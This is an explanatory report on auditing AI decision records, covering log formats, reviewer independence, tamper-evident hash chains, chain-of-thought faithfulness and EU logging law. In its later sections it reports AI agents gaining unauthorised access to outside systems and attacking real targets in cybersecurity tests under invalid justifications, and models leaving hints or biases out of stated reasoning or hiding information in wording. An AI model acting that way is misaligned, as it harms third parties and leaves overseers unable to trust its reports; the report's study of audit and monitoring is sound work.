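# Auditing AI Decision Records: Internal, Third-Party and Automated Review, and Standards Scaled to Risk

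## AI decision records and the three kinds of reviewer

Many organisations let AI systems make decisions, or recommend decisions to a person who makes the final choice. A decision record stores the details of one such decision: the input, the system's version and settings, the output, any stated reasons, the actions that followed and any changes a human made to the result. In the young field of AI auditing, people examine these records and the AI systems themselves to judge whether the decisions were acceptable.

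Auditing AI decision records raises two questions. The first is who should do the reviewing: the organisation itself, an independent outside auditor, or an automated system under an outsider's control. The second is how strict the review should be, and how much consistency to demand of the decisions, given that errors are much more serious in some applications than in others.

Three hypothetical applications differ widely in how many decisions they make and how much harm an error can do. An assistant sorts customer email for a retailer and makes 1,000,000 decisions a month; an error leaves a complaint in the wrong queue for a day. A job-interview screener scores 10,000 interviews a month, and its scores determine which applicants a recruiter meets. A medication-dose adviser recommends 1,000 doses a month across a group of hospitals, and a bad recommendation can kill a patient. Reading one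 month of the email sorter's records at two minutes each would take about 33,000 hours, or full-time work for about 200 people. The screener's records would take 333 hours at the same pace. Two minutes is surely too little for a dose, but even at 15 minutes each, the dose adviser's records would take 250 hours, which is less than full-time work for two people.

### What a decision record holds

No standard list of fields exists yet. Solozobov (2026), in *Decision Trace Schema for Governance Evidence in Real-Time Risk Systems*, went through more than 25 formats for recording automated decisions and found none that covers the model's output, the business rules, the links to other systems and the human oversight in a single record. Solozobov's own format has six groups of fields: the inputs and the trigger, the model or rules that produced the output, the other systems involved, the quality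 of the data and the model's confidence, any human override, and the timing. Only ten fields are compulsory. They fill the first ten rows of this specimen from the email sorter, a simple classifier (all values are invented):

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Format version | 0.3.0 |
| Decision number | 7f3a-0192 |
| Type of decision | Email routing |
| Kind of logic | Model inference |
| Output | "Billing" queue |
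| Human override | None |
| Time | 1 December 2026, 09:14:07 UTC |
| Sequence number | 418,223 |
| Hash chain | Fingerprints of this record and the previous one |
| Level of detail | Lightweight |
| Input (optional at this level) | Fingerprint of the email; full text in the mail archive |
| Model (optional at this level) | Sorter version 12, confidence 0.81 |

A hash, or fingerprint, is a short code computed from a text, and it changes if anyone alters the text. Chaining hashes together makes a tamper-evident log, in which a reader can detect later edits.

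Solozobov intends the lightweight level for the bulk of routine decisions. A reviewer with only the ten compulsory rows learns that some email went to Billing at 09:14 and that nobody moved it. She cannot tell whether Billing was the right queue without the last two rows, because the first ten include neither the email nor the model version.

An agent, a system that works through many steps and calls on other software, needs a longer record because a fault can enter at any step. In *AI Agent Observability in Finance*, Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026) surveyed research on trading agents that run on language models and listed ten things to record. Time-stamped inputs, the model's version and configuration, and human interventions carry over from the classifier's record. Others are specific to agents, such as messages between agents, what an agent stored in memory and when, and the link from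 each order back to its purpose and authorisation. The list also includes the agent's stated reasoning and confidence, its track record over time, records from outside parties such as brokers, and a replay of the decision on identical inputs.

Medicine and data management have their own versions. *ClinGuard* (2026), a framework for clinical agents, has fields for the context the agent saw, its proposal, the critique of that proposal and the action that followed. The format in *Contestable Agents for Data Governance* (2026) numbers every human intervention and attaches a name and a reason to each. A record for the dose adviser could borrow from both:

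| Step | Time | Entry (adviser version 4.2, prompt version 9) |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Trigger | 09:02:10 | Doctor requests a blood-thinner dose for patient 5521 |
| 2. Context | 09:02:12 | Weight 80 kg (entered 11 weeks earlier); kidney clearance 26 mL/min (same morning) |
| 3. Evidence | 09:02:15 | Hospital guideline version 7: 1 mg per kg, once a day if clearance is under 30 |
| 4. Proposal | 09:02:19 | 80 mg once a day; stated reason "reduced for kidney function"; stated confidence 95% |
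| 5. Rule check | 09:02:20 | Maximum-dose rule version 3: pass |
| 6. Human review | 09:20:41 | Pharmacist P-17 approves; reason "matches guideline" |
| 7. Action | 09:20:43 | Order goes to the prescribing system |

The weak point is step 2, where the agent used a weight nearly three months old for a drug whose dose depends on weight. The case looks settled from step 4 onwards, and a record of only the output and the approval would not have shown the problem.

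Ren and colleagues propose testing whether someone with only the records can reconstruct a single decision: what went in, what the agent looked up, which other software it called, what came out and whether a person stepped in. By their provisional coding, no study of trading agents recorded everything needed to pass, and the closest recorded three of the five required elements. *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* (2026) points out that many logs contain enough to replay a decision but too little to judge whether the process was appropriate, for instance whether the right data was available or the model was fit for the purpose.

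The interview screener raises another difficulty because it probably depends on other companies' software. If one vendor's model transcribes the interview and another's scores the transcript, a record of the final score doesn't show where an error came from. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) lists compliance questions for such systems, including whether the logs show when an outside component ran, which version it was and what it returned, and whether the company logs full content or only metadata such as timestamps.

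European law will soon force some of these choices. The EU's AI Act requires makers of high-risk systems to build in automatic logging, and both makers and users to keep the logs for at least six months. Solozobov points out that the Act supplies no data model. According to the National Law Review, the high-risk duties have been postponed to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone uses such as employment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI inside products such as medical devices. The first date would apply to the screener, and the second to the dose adviser if it counts as part of a medical device. The duties probably don't apply to the email sorter. StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging* describes an international standard in preparation, with common requirements and an information model for such logs. In June, Smith (2026) noted in *Two standards, one architecture* that neither this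 standard nor its European counterpart was final.

### What makes a review an audit

People use "audit" loosely in AI, but the word has a fairly exact meaning elsewhere. The International Organization for Standardization's *Guidelines for auditing management systems* (2026) defines an audit as a systematic, independent and documented process. The auditor gathers objective evidence and compares it with a set of requirements, called the audit criteria. Each comparison produces a finding, and the auditor draws a conclusion from all the findings. In financial auditing, this conclusion takes the form of an opinion.

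Suppose the audit criterion is the hospitals' requirement that every weight-based dose be calculated from a weight less than seven days old. An auditor draws 200 of the dose adviser's records and finds older weights in 41 of them. The finding is nonconformity, and the conclusion might be that the hospitals do not have this risk under control. The auditor worked from a sample, as ISO expects, because any audit has limited time and money.

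Monitoring means that the people who run a system watch it continuously. The hospitals' engineers might get an alert when pharmacists suddenly reject more doses than usual. Ren and colleagues distinguish this from audit, which reconstructs past decisions. Engineers can use an alert to stop a fault the same morning, but not to determine whether last month's doses met the rules.

In a model evaluation, testers run the model on prepared cases, such as 500 patients whose correct doses experts have already agreed on. This measures how well the model performs in general, but it doesn't show what happened to patient 5521, whose dose the model may have calculated correctly from an outdated body weight.

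Certification is a formal statement by an outside body that a product or an organisation's procedures meet a published standard. The body normally relies on an audit, though many audits do not lead to certification. ISO classes certification audits as third-party audits, alongside statutory and regulatory audits.

The word "independent" in the definition limits who can carry out an audit. The EU's railway agency, ERA, reproduces an ISO note requiring that auditors not be responsible for what they examine. Diakopoulos (2026), in *Auditing AI Behavior*, makes the same distinction for AI and would call a product team's check of its own system "evaluation" or "assurance" rather than an audit. Diakopoulos also cautions that even a proper audit only produces information, which somebody else still has to act on.

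### Who the reviewers are

ISO sorts audits by the auditor's relation to the organisation. In a first-party audit, the organisation audits itself or has someone do so on its behalf. In a second-party audit, the auditor has a stake in the organisation, typically as a customer. For example, a hospital is a second-party auditor when it inspects the records of the company that supplies its dose adviser. Independent auditing bodies, government agencies and regulators conduct third-party audits.

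In an internal review, employees of the organisation that builds or uses the system examine its decision records. They know the system, can easily question the people who built it, and raise few concerns about trade secrets. But Verma, Padh and Thelisson (2025), in *Can AI be Auditable?*, report that outsiders tend not to find internal audits credible, partly because organisations rarely share the results. If the reviewers built the system themselves, their work may be useful, but it does not meet ISO's definition of an audit.

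A third-party auditor is a separate organisation that examines the records against stated criteria and gives an opinion that others may rely on. For the interview screener, these others include rejected applicants, who cannot see the records themselves. ISO uses "third party" for the hired outsider, but Farley and Lansang (2025), in *AI Auditing*, call that auditor "external" and reserve "third-party" for researchers who investigate a company without its knowledge or approval. Independence is a matter of degree, since the company under audit often pays the auditor.

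An automated external reviewer is software, usually a language model, that examines the records and is controlled by someone other than the audited organisation. A consumer regulator might use one to read all one million records the email sorter produces each month, a task no regulator would staff with people. Ren and colleagues propose an audit agent that works only from records it cannot change, but if the trading firm's own compliance office ran it, the review would still be internal because the firm would control the agent. ISO defines an auditor as a person, so under its definition software can collect and test evidence, but a human has to sign the opinion.

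### Why the choice of reviewer and the choice of standard depend on each other

A rule for the screener might require that equally qualified applicants receive the same decision. If the records hold only a score and a date, no reviewer can tell which applicants were equally qualified, so nobody can enforce the rule and the company could break it for years without anyone noticing.

Suppose a capable auditor has complete access but no criterion for acceptable error. She has the screener score one month's interviews a second time, which tests only one of several kinds of consistency, and 300 of the 10,000 applicants get a different result. That 3% might be unacceptable in hiring, or it might be less than the disagreement between two human recruiters. Without a criterion, she can describe what she found but can't judge whether it is acceptable. ISO's principles are meant to let auditors who work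 separately reach similar conclusions in similar circumstances, which is unlikely if each auditor decides for herself how much error to accept.

Farley and Lansang also warn that, without an outside standard, a company can abuse the process by picking tests its system already meets and announcing that the system "passed". Hired auditors can shift their standards of success too, so bringing in an outsider does not remove the problem.

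A standard's strictness also affects who can do the review. If every decision must be reviewed, two pharmacists could do the work for the dose adviser, but the email sorter's review would in practice have to be automated.

### How unsettled AI auditing still is

Verma and colleagues describe AI auditing as a new field that lacks the established tools, measures and expertise of financial or healthcare auditing. For *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link*, an August 2026 scoping review (a review that maps a body of literature), Davis, Martin and Moon screened 4,259 documents and kept only 58. All 58 concern system integration audits, which examine not just the model but how the parts of an AI system work with each other, with their surroundings and with other systems.

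The reviewers took aerospace as their benchmark. There, a formal audit needs an independent external auditor, a standard or certification framework to follow, and tests at the level of the whole system. The documents met the last condition almost by construction, since the selection criteria demanded it. They did badly on the other two:

- Over half specify no auditor role. Only 44.8% use the word "auditor" at all, and most of those leave the auditor's position and qualifications open.
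- Nearly 75% take an internal approach.
- Fewer than 5% refer to an established standard or certification. The documents set out to assess 33 different qualities, with consistency among them in 39.7% of cases.
- Over 66% of the audits are concepts or proposals, according to the review's discussion. (Its results section has 65.5%, which is 38 of the 58.)

Davis and colleagues conclude that these audits look more like evaluations than formal audits. That seems fair for this sample, but it covers only one class of audit and draws mainly on academic databases, so it may well miss commercial work. The searches also ended in November 2024. Healthcare accounts for 34.5% of the documents and hiring for 12.1%, which puts the dose adviser and the interview screener in the two best-studied fields. The sample includes very little on automated reviewers. AI or robotic agents played a part in 5.2% of the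 audits, or three documents.

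## What a decision record can and cannot prove

An employee, an outside auditor and a language model would all start from the same records, so a fault in the records limits every kind of review. The adviser calculated patient 5521's blood-thinner dose from a weight nearly three months old. If she has lost 20 kg since that weighing, bleeds badly after a week on 80 mg a day, and sues, the record becomes evidence. Both the hospital and the adviser's maker would then be better off if it showed a recent weight.

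### Could someone have altered it?

Evidence independence is the degree to which the party under review is unable to alter or invent the records. Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, grade it from 0 to 3, according to the most powerful cheat the evidence can withstand:

| Grade | Kind of evidence | Who could still falsify it unnoticed |
|---|---|---|
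| 0 | The agent's own account of what it did | The agent, and everyone below |
| 1 | Ordinary logs that the provider controls | The operator, the hosting company or the provider |
| 2 | Signed entries in a log whose summary an outsider holds | The provider, by inventing an entry before logging it |
| 3 | Records made inside attested hardware | Someone who breaks the hardware's own protection |

Attested hardware is a processor with a sealed-off area that even the machine's owner can't normally tamper with. It issues a signed statement of which program ran there, and an auditor compares this with the program's published fingerprint. The program can still be wrong, since a dose adviser running on attested hardware would have calculated the same dose from the patient's old weight.

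Grade 2 depends on the hash chain, which appeared in the email sorter's record. A toy version is simple enough to work by hand. Multiply the previous entry's fingerprint by 7, add the new entry's number, divide by 97 and keep the remainder. Three facts from patient 5521's record then give this chain:

| Entry | Number | Working | Fingerprint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age of the weight, in days | 77 | 7 × 0 + 77 = 77 | 77 |
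| Dose, in mg | 80 | 7 × 77 + 80 = 619 | 37 |
| Number of the approving pharmacist | 17 | 7 × 37 + 17 = 276 | 82 |

Now suppose someone changes the age of the weight from 77 days to 3. The three fingerprints should then be 3, 4 and 45, but the log still has 77, 37 and 82. Anyone who repeats the arithmetic will see the mismatch.

A cheat who controls the whole log can repeat the arithmetic too. He replaces all three fingerprints with 3, 4 and 45, and the chain is consistent again. The only thing that can expose him is a copy of the old final fingerprint, 82, in the hands of someone he can't influence. A hash chain without an outside witness therefore offers little protection against the log's owner. (The toy hash has a weakness that real ones lack: a weight 174 days old would also give 77. With a modern hash, nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same fingerprint.)

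Large logs often use a Merkle tree, which combines fingerprints in pairs instead of in a line. With three entries, the software combines the fingerprints of the first two, then combines the result with the third to get a single code, the root. To check the dose entry, an auditor needs only that entry, the fingerprints of the other two and the root that the witness holds. Checking any one of the email sorter's million monthly records takes about 20 fingerprints. The auditor can also check that today's root extends yesterday's, to confirm that nobody has replaced the older entries. The witness has to receive roots often, though, because if the hospital sends one each midnight, it can rewrite the day's entries until then.

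Ghanem and Al-Bander give an audit the lowest grade of any record on which its conclusion depends, so a single unsigned weight entry would lower the whole dose audit to grade 1. They also built a numerical model of how much this matters. In one configuration, a regulator appoints the auditor, whose software shares nothing with the system under review, but the records are ordinary provider logs. The auditor catches 86% of one kind of fault that leaves a trace in such logs and 100% of another. It catches none of the two kinds that leave no trace, one of which is an operator rewriting the log afterwards. They chose the model's inputs rather than measuring them, and the zero follows directly from an assumption, though a reasonable one, because even a very good auditor has nothing to examine once someone has erased the evidence without trace.

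### Is it complete?

A tamper-resistant record can still cover only part of an event. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite an example from Joel Hillier of Certisyn, a company that fingerprints public web pages to detect changes. Its software stopped reading a page at 8,388,608 bytes (eight megabytes). Hillier had to exclude 82 of 3,413 addresses because the software might have read only part of the page, and in 74 of these it had stopped at exactly that limit. The fingerprints were correct, and a witness could have vouched for them, but they covered only the first eight megabytes.

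Ghanem and Al-Bander adopt Hillier's remedy, which is to attach a declaration of scope to every record that matters to the conclusion. The declaration states whether the observation finished, which population the record comes from, and what the record-keeper excluded and why. Without it, the auditor may draw conclusions only about the part observed. Ghanem and Al-Bander keep the declaration separate from the grades because a record's completeness does not determine how hard it is to forge.

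The interview screener could easily have this problem. Suppose the transcription service cuts off after 30 minutes and an applicant gives her best answer in minute 40. The signed record of her interview is authentic, and the score follows from the transcript. A reviewer who doesn't know about the cut-off would find nothing wrong.

A declaration can be mistaken, so an auditor should also count decisions using a source other than the log. If the hospital pharmacies dispensed 1,000 doses on the adviser's recommendation and the log has 970, 30 decisions are missing. An auditor can use sequence numbers in the log to detect a deleted entry, but not a decision that the system never logged.

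An organisation can miss relevant records even when it searches its own intact files. On July 30, 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to outsiders' systems during cybersecurity tests. It had scanned about 141,000 transcripts in which it believed Claude could have had internet access. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the AI-driven search used for that scan missed a set of transcripts, which contained a fourth incident. The company noticed the omission in August while assembling material for the outside evaluator METR. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first pass flagged 9.2 million of them for Claude to review, and the search found the same four incidents and no others as severe.

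### Are the stated reasons the real ones?

Patient 5521's record also includes a reason for the dose, "reduced for kidney function". Language models write such reasons fluently, but the reasons may not describe how the models reached their answers.

A reviewer first needs to know whether she is reading the raw reasoning a model wrote before it answered (its chain of thought), the provider's summary of that reasoning, or the explanation shown to the user. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) distinguish these three in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*. A summary can omit hesitations and reversals that a reviewer would want to know about, and can make the reasoning look more coherent than it was.

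Researchers call a model's reasoning "faithful" if it reflects what actually produced the answer, and a common test is to plant a hint. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, gave 12 open-weight reasoning models 498 multiple-choice questions, first without a hint and then with hints towards a wrong answer, such as a claim that a Stanford professor favoured it. When a model switched to the hinted answer, Young checked whether its reasoning acknowledged the hint. It did in 69.7% of the 10,276 switches, with rates ranging from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Models acknowledged a supposedly stolen answer key in 79.4% of cases, but acknowledged a claim that they had given the same answer before in only 35.5%.

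These rates depend heavily on the method. When Young classified the same cases in a different way, the overall rate was 82.6%. Chen and colleagues, whose work Young set out to extend, had found rates of 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. Young found 74.8% for DeepSeek-R1 and suggests that the difference comes from more explicit hints, a broader definition of acknowledgement and perhaps an updated model.

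The results of a cruder keyword search are more useful for record-keeping. Words referring to the hint appeared in about 87.5% of the reasoning traces but only 28.6% of the final answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93.0% and zero. Some of this gap is probably harmless, since multiple-choice answers can be very short. But a company that stores only the final explanation would lose most of the acknowledgements.

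*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) objects to judging whether reasoning is faithful by whether it mentions a hint. Faithful reasoning can leave the hint out, and reasoning can mention a hint that had no influence, for instance while checking an answer at the end. The objection is serious, and it makes experiments that count changed decisions in realistic tasks more valuable.

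In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) ran such an experiment on hiring, loans and university admissions. For hiring, seven models read a CV and a job description and decided whether to interview the candidate. Another model had proposed factors that might affect the decision, and the researchers produced pairs of applications meant to differ in only one of them. They counted a factor as an unmentioned bias if changing it shifted decisions significantly and the models' reasoning cited it in no more than 30% of the cases where the decision flipped. They use "bias" for any systematic shift, fair or unfair.

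The researchers found an unmentioned preference for female candidates in five of the seven models, and an unmentioned preference for candidates with names or affiliations associated with Black people in five. Most of these shifts were three to five percentage points. With a three-point shift, a screener would invite 30 more of every 1,000 applicants in the favoured group than of 1,000 otherwise identical applicants outside it. In the loan task, Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, and it cited religion in only 12.4% of the decisions that flipped. In one pair of applications with identical finances, it treated debt as decisive in one and as outweighed by creditworthiness in the other. Either explanation would look sensible in a record, and the problem is visible only when the two are compared. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and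 some edits to the applications may have changed more than the intended factor, but the researchers saw the gender and race effects in all three tasks.

There is also good evidence on the other side. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) tested whether explanations help an observer predict what a model will do next in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*. For example, a model judged whether a patient had heart disease and explained its answer. Five other models then predicted its answer for a similar patient, with and without the explanation. If the explanation raises their accuracy from *a* to *b*, its score is (*b* − *a*) / (1 − *a*), the share of the possible improvement it achieves. A rise from 80% to 84% scores 20%.

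Across 18 models and 7,000 pairs of cases, the scores ran from 11% to 37%. A model's own explanations also helped more than those written for the same answers by other models, including stronger ones. But between 5% and 15% of explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue into four men instead of swerving into four women, and explained that it was following a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it swerved into the four men.

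The two sets of results are compatible. Stated reasons are informative on average, so an auditor can use them as leads. But she can't use them to rule out a factor they don't mention, which is often what she wants to do when auditing the screener.

Faithful reasoning wouldn't guarantee a correct review either. Li and colleagues had three OpenAI models jointly grade another model's analyses of security flaws in code, and gave the graders the correct answers. On 59 test cases, the graders exactly matched a human expert's grades 42% of the time, while labelling every analysis "correct" would have matched 53% of the time. Across the three models whose work they graded, the graders marked only 4 of 34 incorrect analyses as incorrect.

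Tests with planted hints detect only one way reasoning can mislead, which is when a model invents a justification after settling on its answer. Davies and Bearman (2026) describe two more in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*. The model may need to write text to compute its answer even though the words don't reflect the computation, or it may hide information in its choice of words. Testers check for the first by editing the reasoning and seeing whether performance falls as expected, and for the second by paraphrasing the reasoning. By mid-October 2026, no leading developer had reported a full set of these tests, though OpenAI did disclose that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra, released in September, was substantially harder to monitor than that of earlier models. Newer models may therefore leave less informative records, even if they make better decisions.

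### Can anyone replay the decision?

If stated reasons are unreliable, an auditor can run the recorded input through the system again, but she may get a different answer even if no one did anything wrong. A language model assigns probabilities to possible next words, or fragments of words, and the software usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. A different word early on can change the rest of the answer.

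Switching off this randomness doesn't always make a model's output repeatable. Computers round numbers as they add, so the order of addition can change the result. In standard double-precision arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. Providers process many customers' requests together, and the number of requests in a batch can affect the order of addition. If two words are almost equally likely, a tiny difference can change which one the model picks. Exact repetition is possible with enough control over the software and hardware. Li and colleagues ran an open-weight model twice under fixed conditions and got identical text in every case. A hospital that rents a model over the internet rarely has that control, and the provider may have updated or retired the model in the meantime.

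An agent is even harder to replay because it acts on what other software returns. The auditor can supply the saved results of its original searches, but if the agent makes a different search during the replay, the record has no result for it. She then has to either let the agent use live systems, whose contents have changed, or build a simulation.

Many replays show how often a system behaves in a certain way. In July 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) discovered that AI agents in one of its cybersecurity tests had taken unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. AISI's *Incident Report*, published in August, counted 10 such runs out of 122 across several models. For Claude Mythos 5 alone, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) gives 9 out of 43, or 21%. At that rate, a single replay would look harmless about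 four times in five, and ten independent replays would all look harmless about one time in ten.

Replays can also test a stated reason. In AISI's *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) reran the scenario in simulation. As in the original incident, the model often reasoned, with invalid justifications, that its targets were part of the simulation. But it also frequently attacked in situations where, when the researchers asked it directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. They found similar results in models from other providers. Someone with only the original transcript might have attributed the whole episode to a factual mistake.

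Patient 5521's lawyers could similarly rerun the adviser many times with her true weight of 60 kg to see whether the dose usually falls to 60 mg. They could also rerun it as if her kidneys were healthy. If it still recommended one dose a day, the stated reason would be doubtful. Such tests show how the system tends to behave, which is strong evidence of what happened on the day, but not proof.

### What European law requires of logs

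The EU's AI Act requires less than this. Article 12 requires high-risk systems to keep automatic logs that help people identify risks and substantial modifications and monitor the system in use. It sets specific minimum contents only for remote biometric identification: the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match and the people who verified the result. Articles 19 and 26 require makers and users, respectively, to keep the logs they control for at least six months, though other laws can override this minimum. An employer that rents its interview screener from a vendor may control very few of the logs.

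Article 12 does not require logs to be tamper-evident, as Ghanem and Al-Bander point out, so an ordinary grade 1 log could apparently satisfy it. They find the same gap in the British government's AI Risk Management Toolkit of September 2026, under which public bodies should keep logs and preserve materials but need not make later changes detectable. ISO/IEC 24970, the international logging standard in preparation, might be more specific.

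### The Post Office Horizon case

British courts have convicted people based on computer records that others could alter. In 1999 the Post Office began installing Horizon, Fujitsu's accounting system, in its branches. Subpostmasters, most of them self-employed, ran the branches, and the Post Office held them responsible for any shortfall that Horizon showed. By 2015 the Post Office had prosecuted about 700 people, typically for theft, fraud or false accounting. For most of that period, English courts presumed that a computer was working properly unless there was evidence that it wasn't. Subpostmasters had little chance of finding such evidence, because Fujitsu held the detailed transaction data and the list of known errors.

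In *Bates v Post Office* (December 2019), Mr Justice Fraser found that bugs in Horizon had caused false shortfalls. He also found that Fujitsu staff could change branch accounts remotely without the subpostmaster's knowledge, which the Post Office had denied for years. The Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in April 2021, and Parliament quashed hundreds more by an Act in 2024.

On Ghanem and Al-Bander's scale, Horizon's records would probably get grade 1. Grade 2 records would have shown if anyone had rewritten old entries. A Fujitsu engineer could still have added a new transaction through the normal route, unless each entry also carried a signature that only the branch could produce. The bugs would also have remained, because a tamper-evident log preserves whatever figures are entered, including wrong ones.

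The evidence was also incomplete. The Court of Appeal criticised the Post Office for prosecuting people without obtaining the fuller transaction data that Fujitsu held. With that data and the error list, an independent expert could have replayed a branch's transactions and looked for the point where the accounts went wrong. Subpostmasters also needed evidence from outside Horizon, such as bank records and customers' receipts. For patient 5521, the equivalent might be a reading from the ward's scales.

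## Review by the organisation itself

The Post Office investigated the shortfalls in its branches, brought the prosecutions and demanded the missing money for itself. Large organisations usually try to prevent such conflicts by separating the people who run a system from the people who check it. A common arrangement is the three lines model, which the Institute of Internal Auditors, the profession's international association, revised in 2020. At a company that uses the interview screener to hire staff, it might look like this:

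| Line | Who belongs to it | What they do with the decision records |
|---|---|---|
| First | Recruiters, and the engineers who maintain the screener | Look up a record when a score seems odd, and correct the score |
| Second | Compliance and data-protection staff | Write the rules for using the screener and check some records against them every month |
| Third | Internal auditors, who report to the board | Test every year or two whether the records are complete and the other groups' checks work |

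Recruiters and engineers who check their own work aren't auditing it in ISO's sense. Compliance staff are a borderline case because they don't run the screener, but they wrote its rules and usually answer to the same chief executive as the head of recruitment. Internal auditors are furthest from the work they examine, though the company still pays their salaries.

All three groups can miss the same fault if they depend on the same log. Anthropic gave roughly 50,000 contractors access to its models with the bioweapon filters off, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. A setting meant only for internal use had stopped the filters from blocking anything and had also switched off their logging, so the messages they flagged never reached a reviewer. Anthropic had to run Claude Sonnet 5 over every message the contractors had written,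 using the raw transcripts.

### An internal audit of the interview screener

Internal auditors usually start from a list of the organisation's risks, ranked by likelihood and impact. In *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) describe the next steps: auditors trace how each risk could lead to harm, list the controls along the way, and audit the controls where the most risk remains. The board approves the resulting plan.

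Suppose the employer's plan includes the risk that the screener rejects good applicants because of faulty records. The auditor had no part in choosing or building the screener. She limits the audit to October's 10,000 interviews and takes her criteria from the company's hiring policy, which requires every score to reflect the whole interview.

She begins by talking to the people who run the system. An engineer mentions that the transcription vendor charges by the half-hour, and she wonders what happens to longer interviews. Only 50 of October's interviews ran over 30 minutes. A random sample of 300 records would have a 97% chance of leaving out any given long interview, and about a 22% chance (0.97⁵⁰) of missing all 50. She therefore adds all 50 to her random sample.

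All 50 transcripts stop at exactly 30 minutes. The auditor has the full recordings transcribed and scored, and 11 applicants who had failed now pass the threshold for meeting a recruiter. To check that this isn't random variation, she rescores the shortened transcripts several times, and those 11 applicants fail every time.

Compliance staff's control for this was to confirm each week that every interview had a transcript, but they never compared the transcript's length with the recording's. Auditors distinguish a badly designed control, like this one, from a well-designed control that people don't carry out. The remedies differ, since reminding staff to do the weekly check wouldn't have helped any of the 11 applicants.

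The auditor's report might present the finding in the format that Gomez and colleagues use for their own specimen:

| Part of the finding | Entry |
|---|---|
| Risk rating | High |
| Finding | Transcripts stop at 30 minutes; this affected all 50 longer interviews in October |
| Impact | The company rejected 11 applicants on incomplete evidence |
| Recommendation | Remove the limit, compare each transcript's length with the recording's, and reconsider the 11 |
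| Management's response | Agreed; due 15 December |
| Owner | Head of recruitment |

In January she retests the long interviews and closes the finding only if their transcripts are complete. She may be unable to help people who applied before October. If the company deletes recordings after 30 days, nobody can score their full interviews now. In the example finding from Gomez and colleagues, an AI company's normal deletion schedule similarly removed conversations before anyone could investigate an incident. They suggest keeping flagged sessions longer, for example for 90 days.

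An earlier audit might have spared the 11 applicants. *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (2020), by Raji, Smart, White and colleagues, most of them at Google, argues for auditing AI systems earlier, and much of the later work on internal AI audits builds on it. At the time, outsiders often audited AI systems only after release, when any harm had already begun. The paper proposes an audit process that runs alongside a system's development from the first design. Auditors settle the scope and the principles that apply, map the people and components involved, collect the documents and test the system. They then consider whether the remaining risks are acceptable, and can recommend abandoning the product.

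For the screener, auditors would have identified the transcription vendor at the mapping stage, and a tester might well have tried a 40-minute interview. But an audit before launch can't detect a limit that the vendor introduces a year later, so the company would still need to review its decision records.

### Internal audit at AI companies

Internal audit departments are standard in banks and listed companies. Frontier AI companies, which build the most capable models, have relied more on outside tests of particular models and on security certificates. In December 2025 Gomez and colleagues found little evidence that anyone was checking the companies' safety governance and controls as a whole. They also note that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires signatories to make the board or an equivalent body responsible for assurance that the company manages systemic risks adequately.

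Gomez and colleagues compare three ways to staff an internal audit department. A company can employ all the auditors itself, hire an outside firm to do nearly everything, or employ a head of audit who brings in specialists for particular jobs. They rate the risks of each:

| Staffing | Risk to independence | Risk of lacking expertise | Risk to information security | Risk of high cost and inflexibility |
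|---|---|---|---|---|
| In-house | Medium | Medium | Low | Medium |
| Mixed | Low | Low | Medium | Low |
| Outsourced | Low | Medium | High | Medium |

In-house auditors can work with sensitive records without moving them off the company's systems, and they can follow a problem for years, but outsiders may doubt their independence. An outside firm knows how to run an audit and can start quickly, but it has to learn how the company works and may also be trying to sell the company other services. Companies can change their approach later. Monzo, a British bank, began with fully outsourced internal audit, moved to a mixed arrangement and had a largely in-house department by 2024.

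Gomez and colleagues prefer the mixed arrangement, partly because the head of audit can keep the most sensitive material away from the outside specialists. In their example, METR reviewed an Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage by Anthropic's models, relying mainly on the company's answers to detailed questions instead of inspecting the underlying sensitive evidence. This protects secrets, but it weakens the case for rating the risk to independence as low, because an outsider who works from the company's answers can't easily tell when one is wrong. The ratings are the researchers' judgements, based on auditing standards and experience in other industries, and nobody has yet measured which arrangement finds more faults at an AI company.

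Access affects how much any of these auditors can conclude. With only policies and organisation charts, an auditor can report that a company has a sensible rule, but not that people follow it. Gomez and colleagues cite Equifax, an American credit-reporting company that had documented risk-management procedures but left known security flaws unpatched, which hackers exploited in 2017. For an AI company, the equivalent of checking the patches is reading logs and incident records. If the auditors can't see these, professional standards let them offer only "limited assurance", a weaker conclusion than the usual "reasonable assurance".

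Deciding how often to audit is harder at an AI company than at a bank. Auditors normally review high-risk areas once a year, but frontier companies release a major model about every 110 days, so an annual finding could be three models out of date. Quarterly audits would be more current, but the paper's sample plan allots 100 days to one audit of a single dangerous-capability test, so auditing that test quarterly would take 400 days a year. Gomez and colleagues would reserve such frequent audits for the riskiest areas and the aftermath of incidents. They also suggest quick reviews lasting six to eight weeks and software that tests some controls continuously, though the software would itself need auditing.

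### Can insiders challenge their own organisation?

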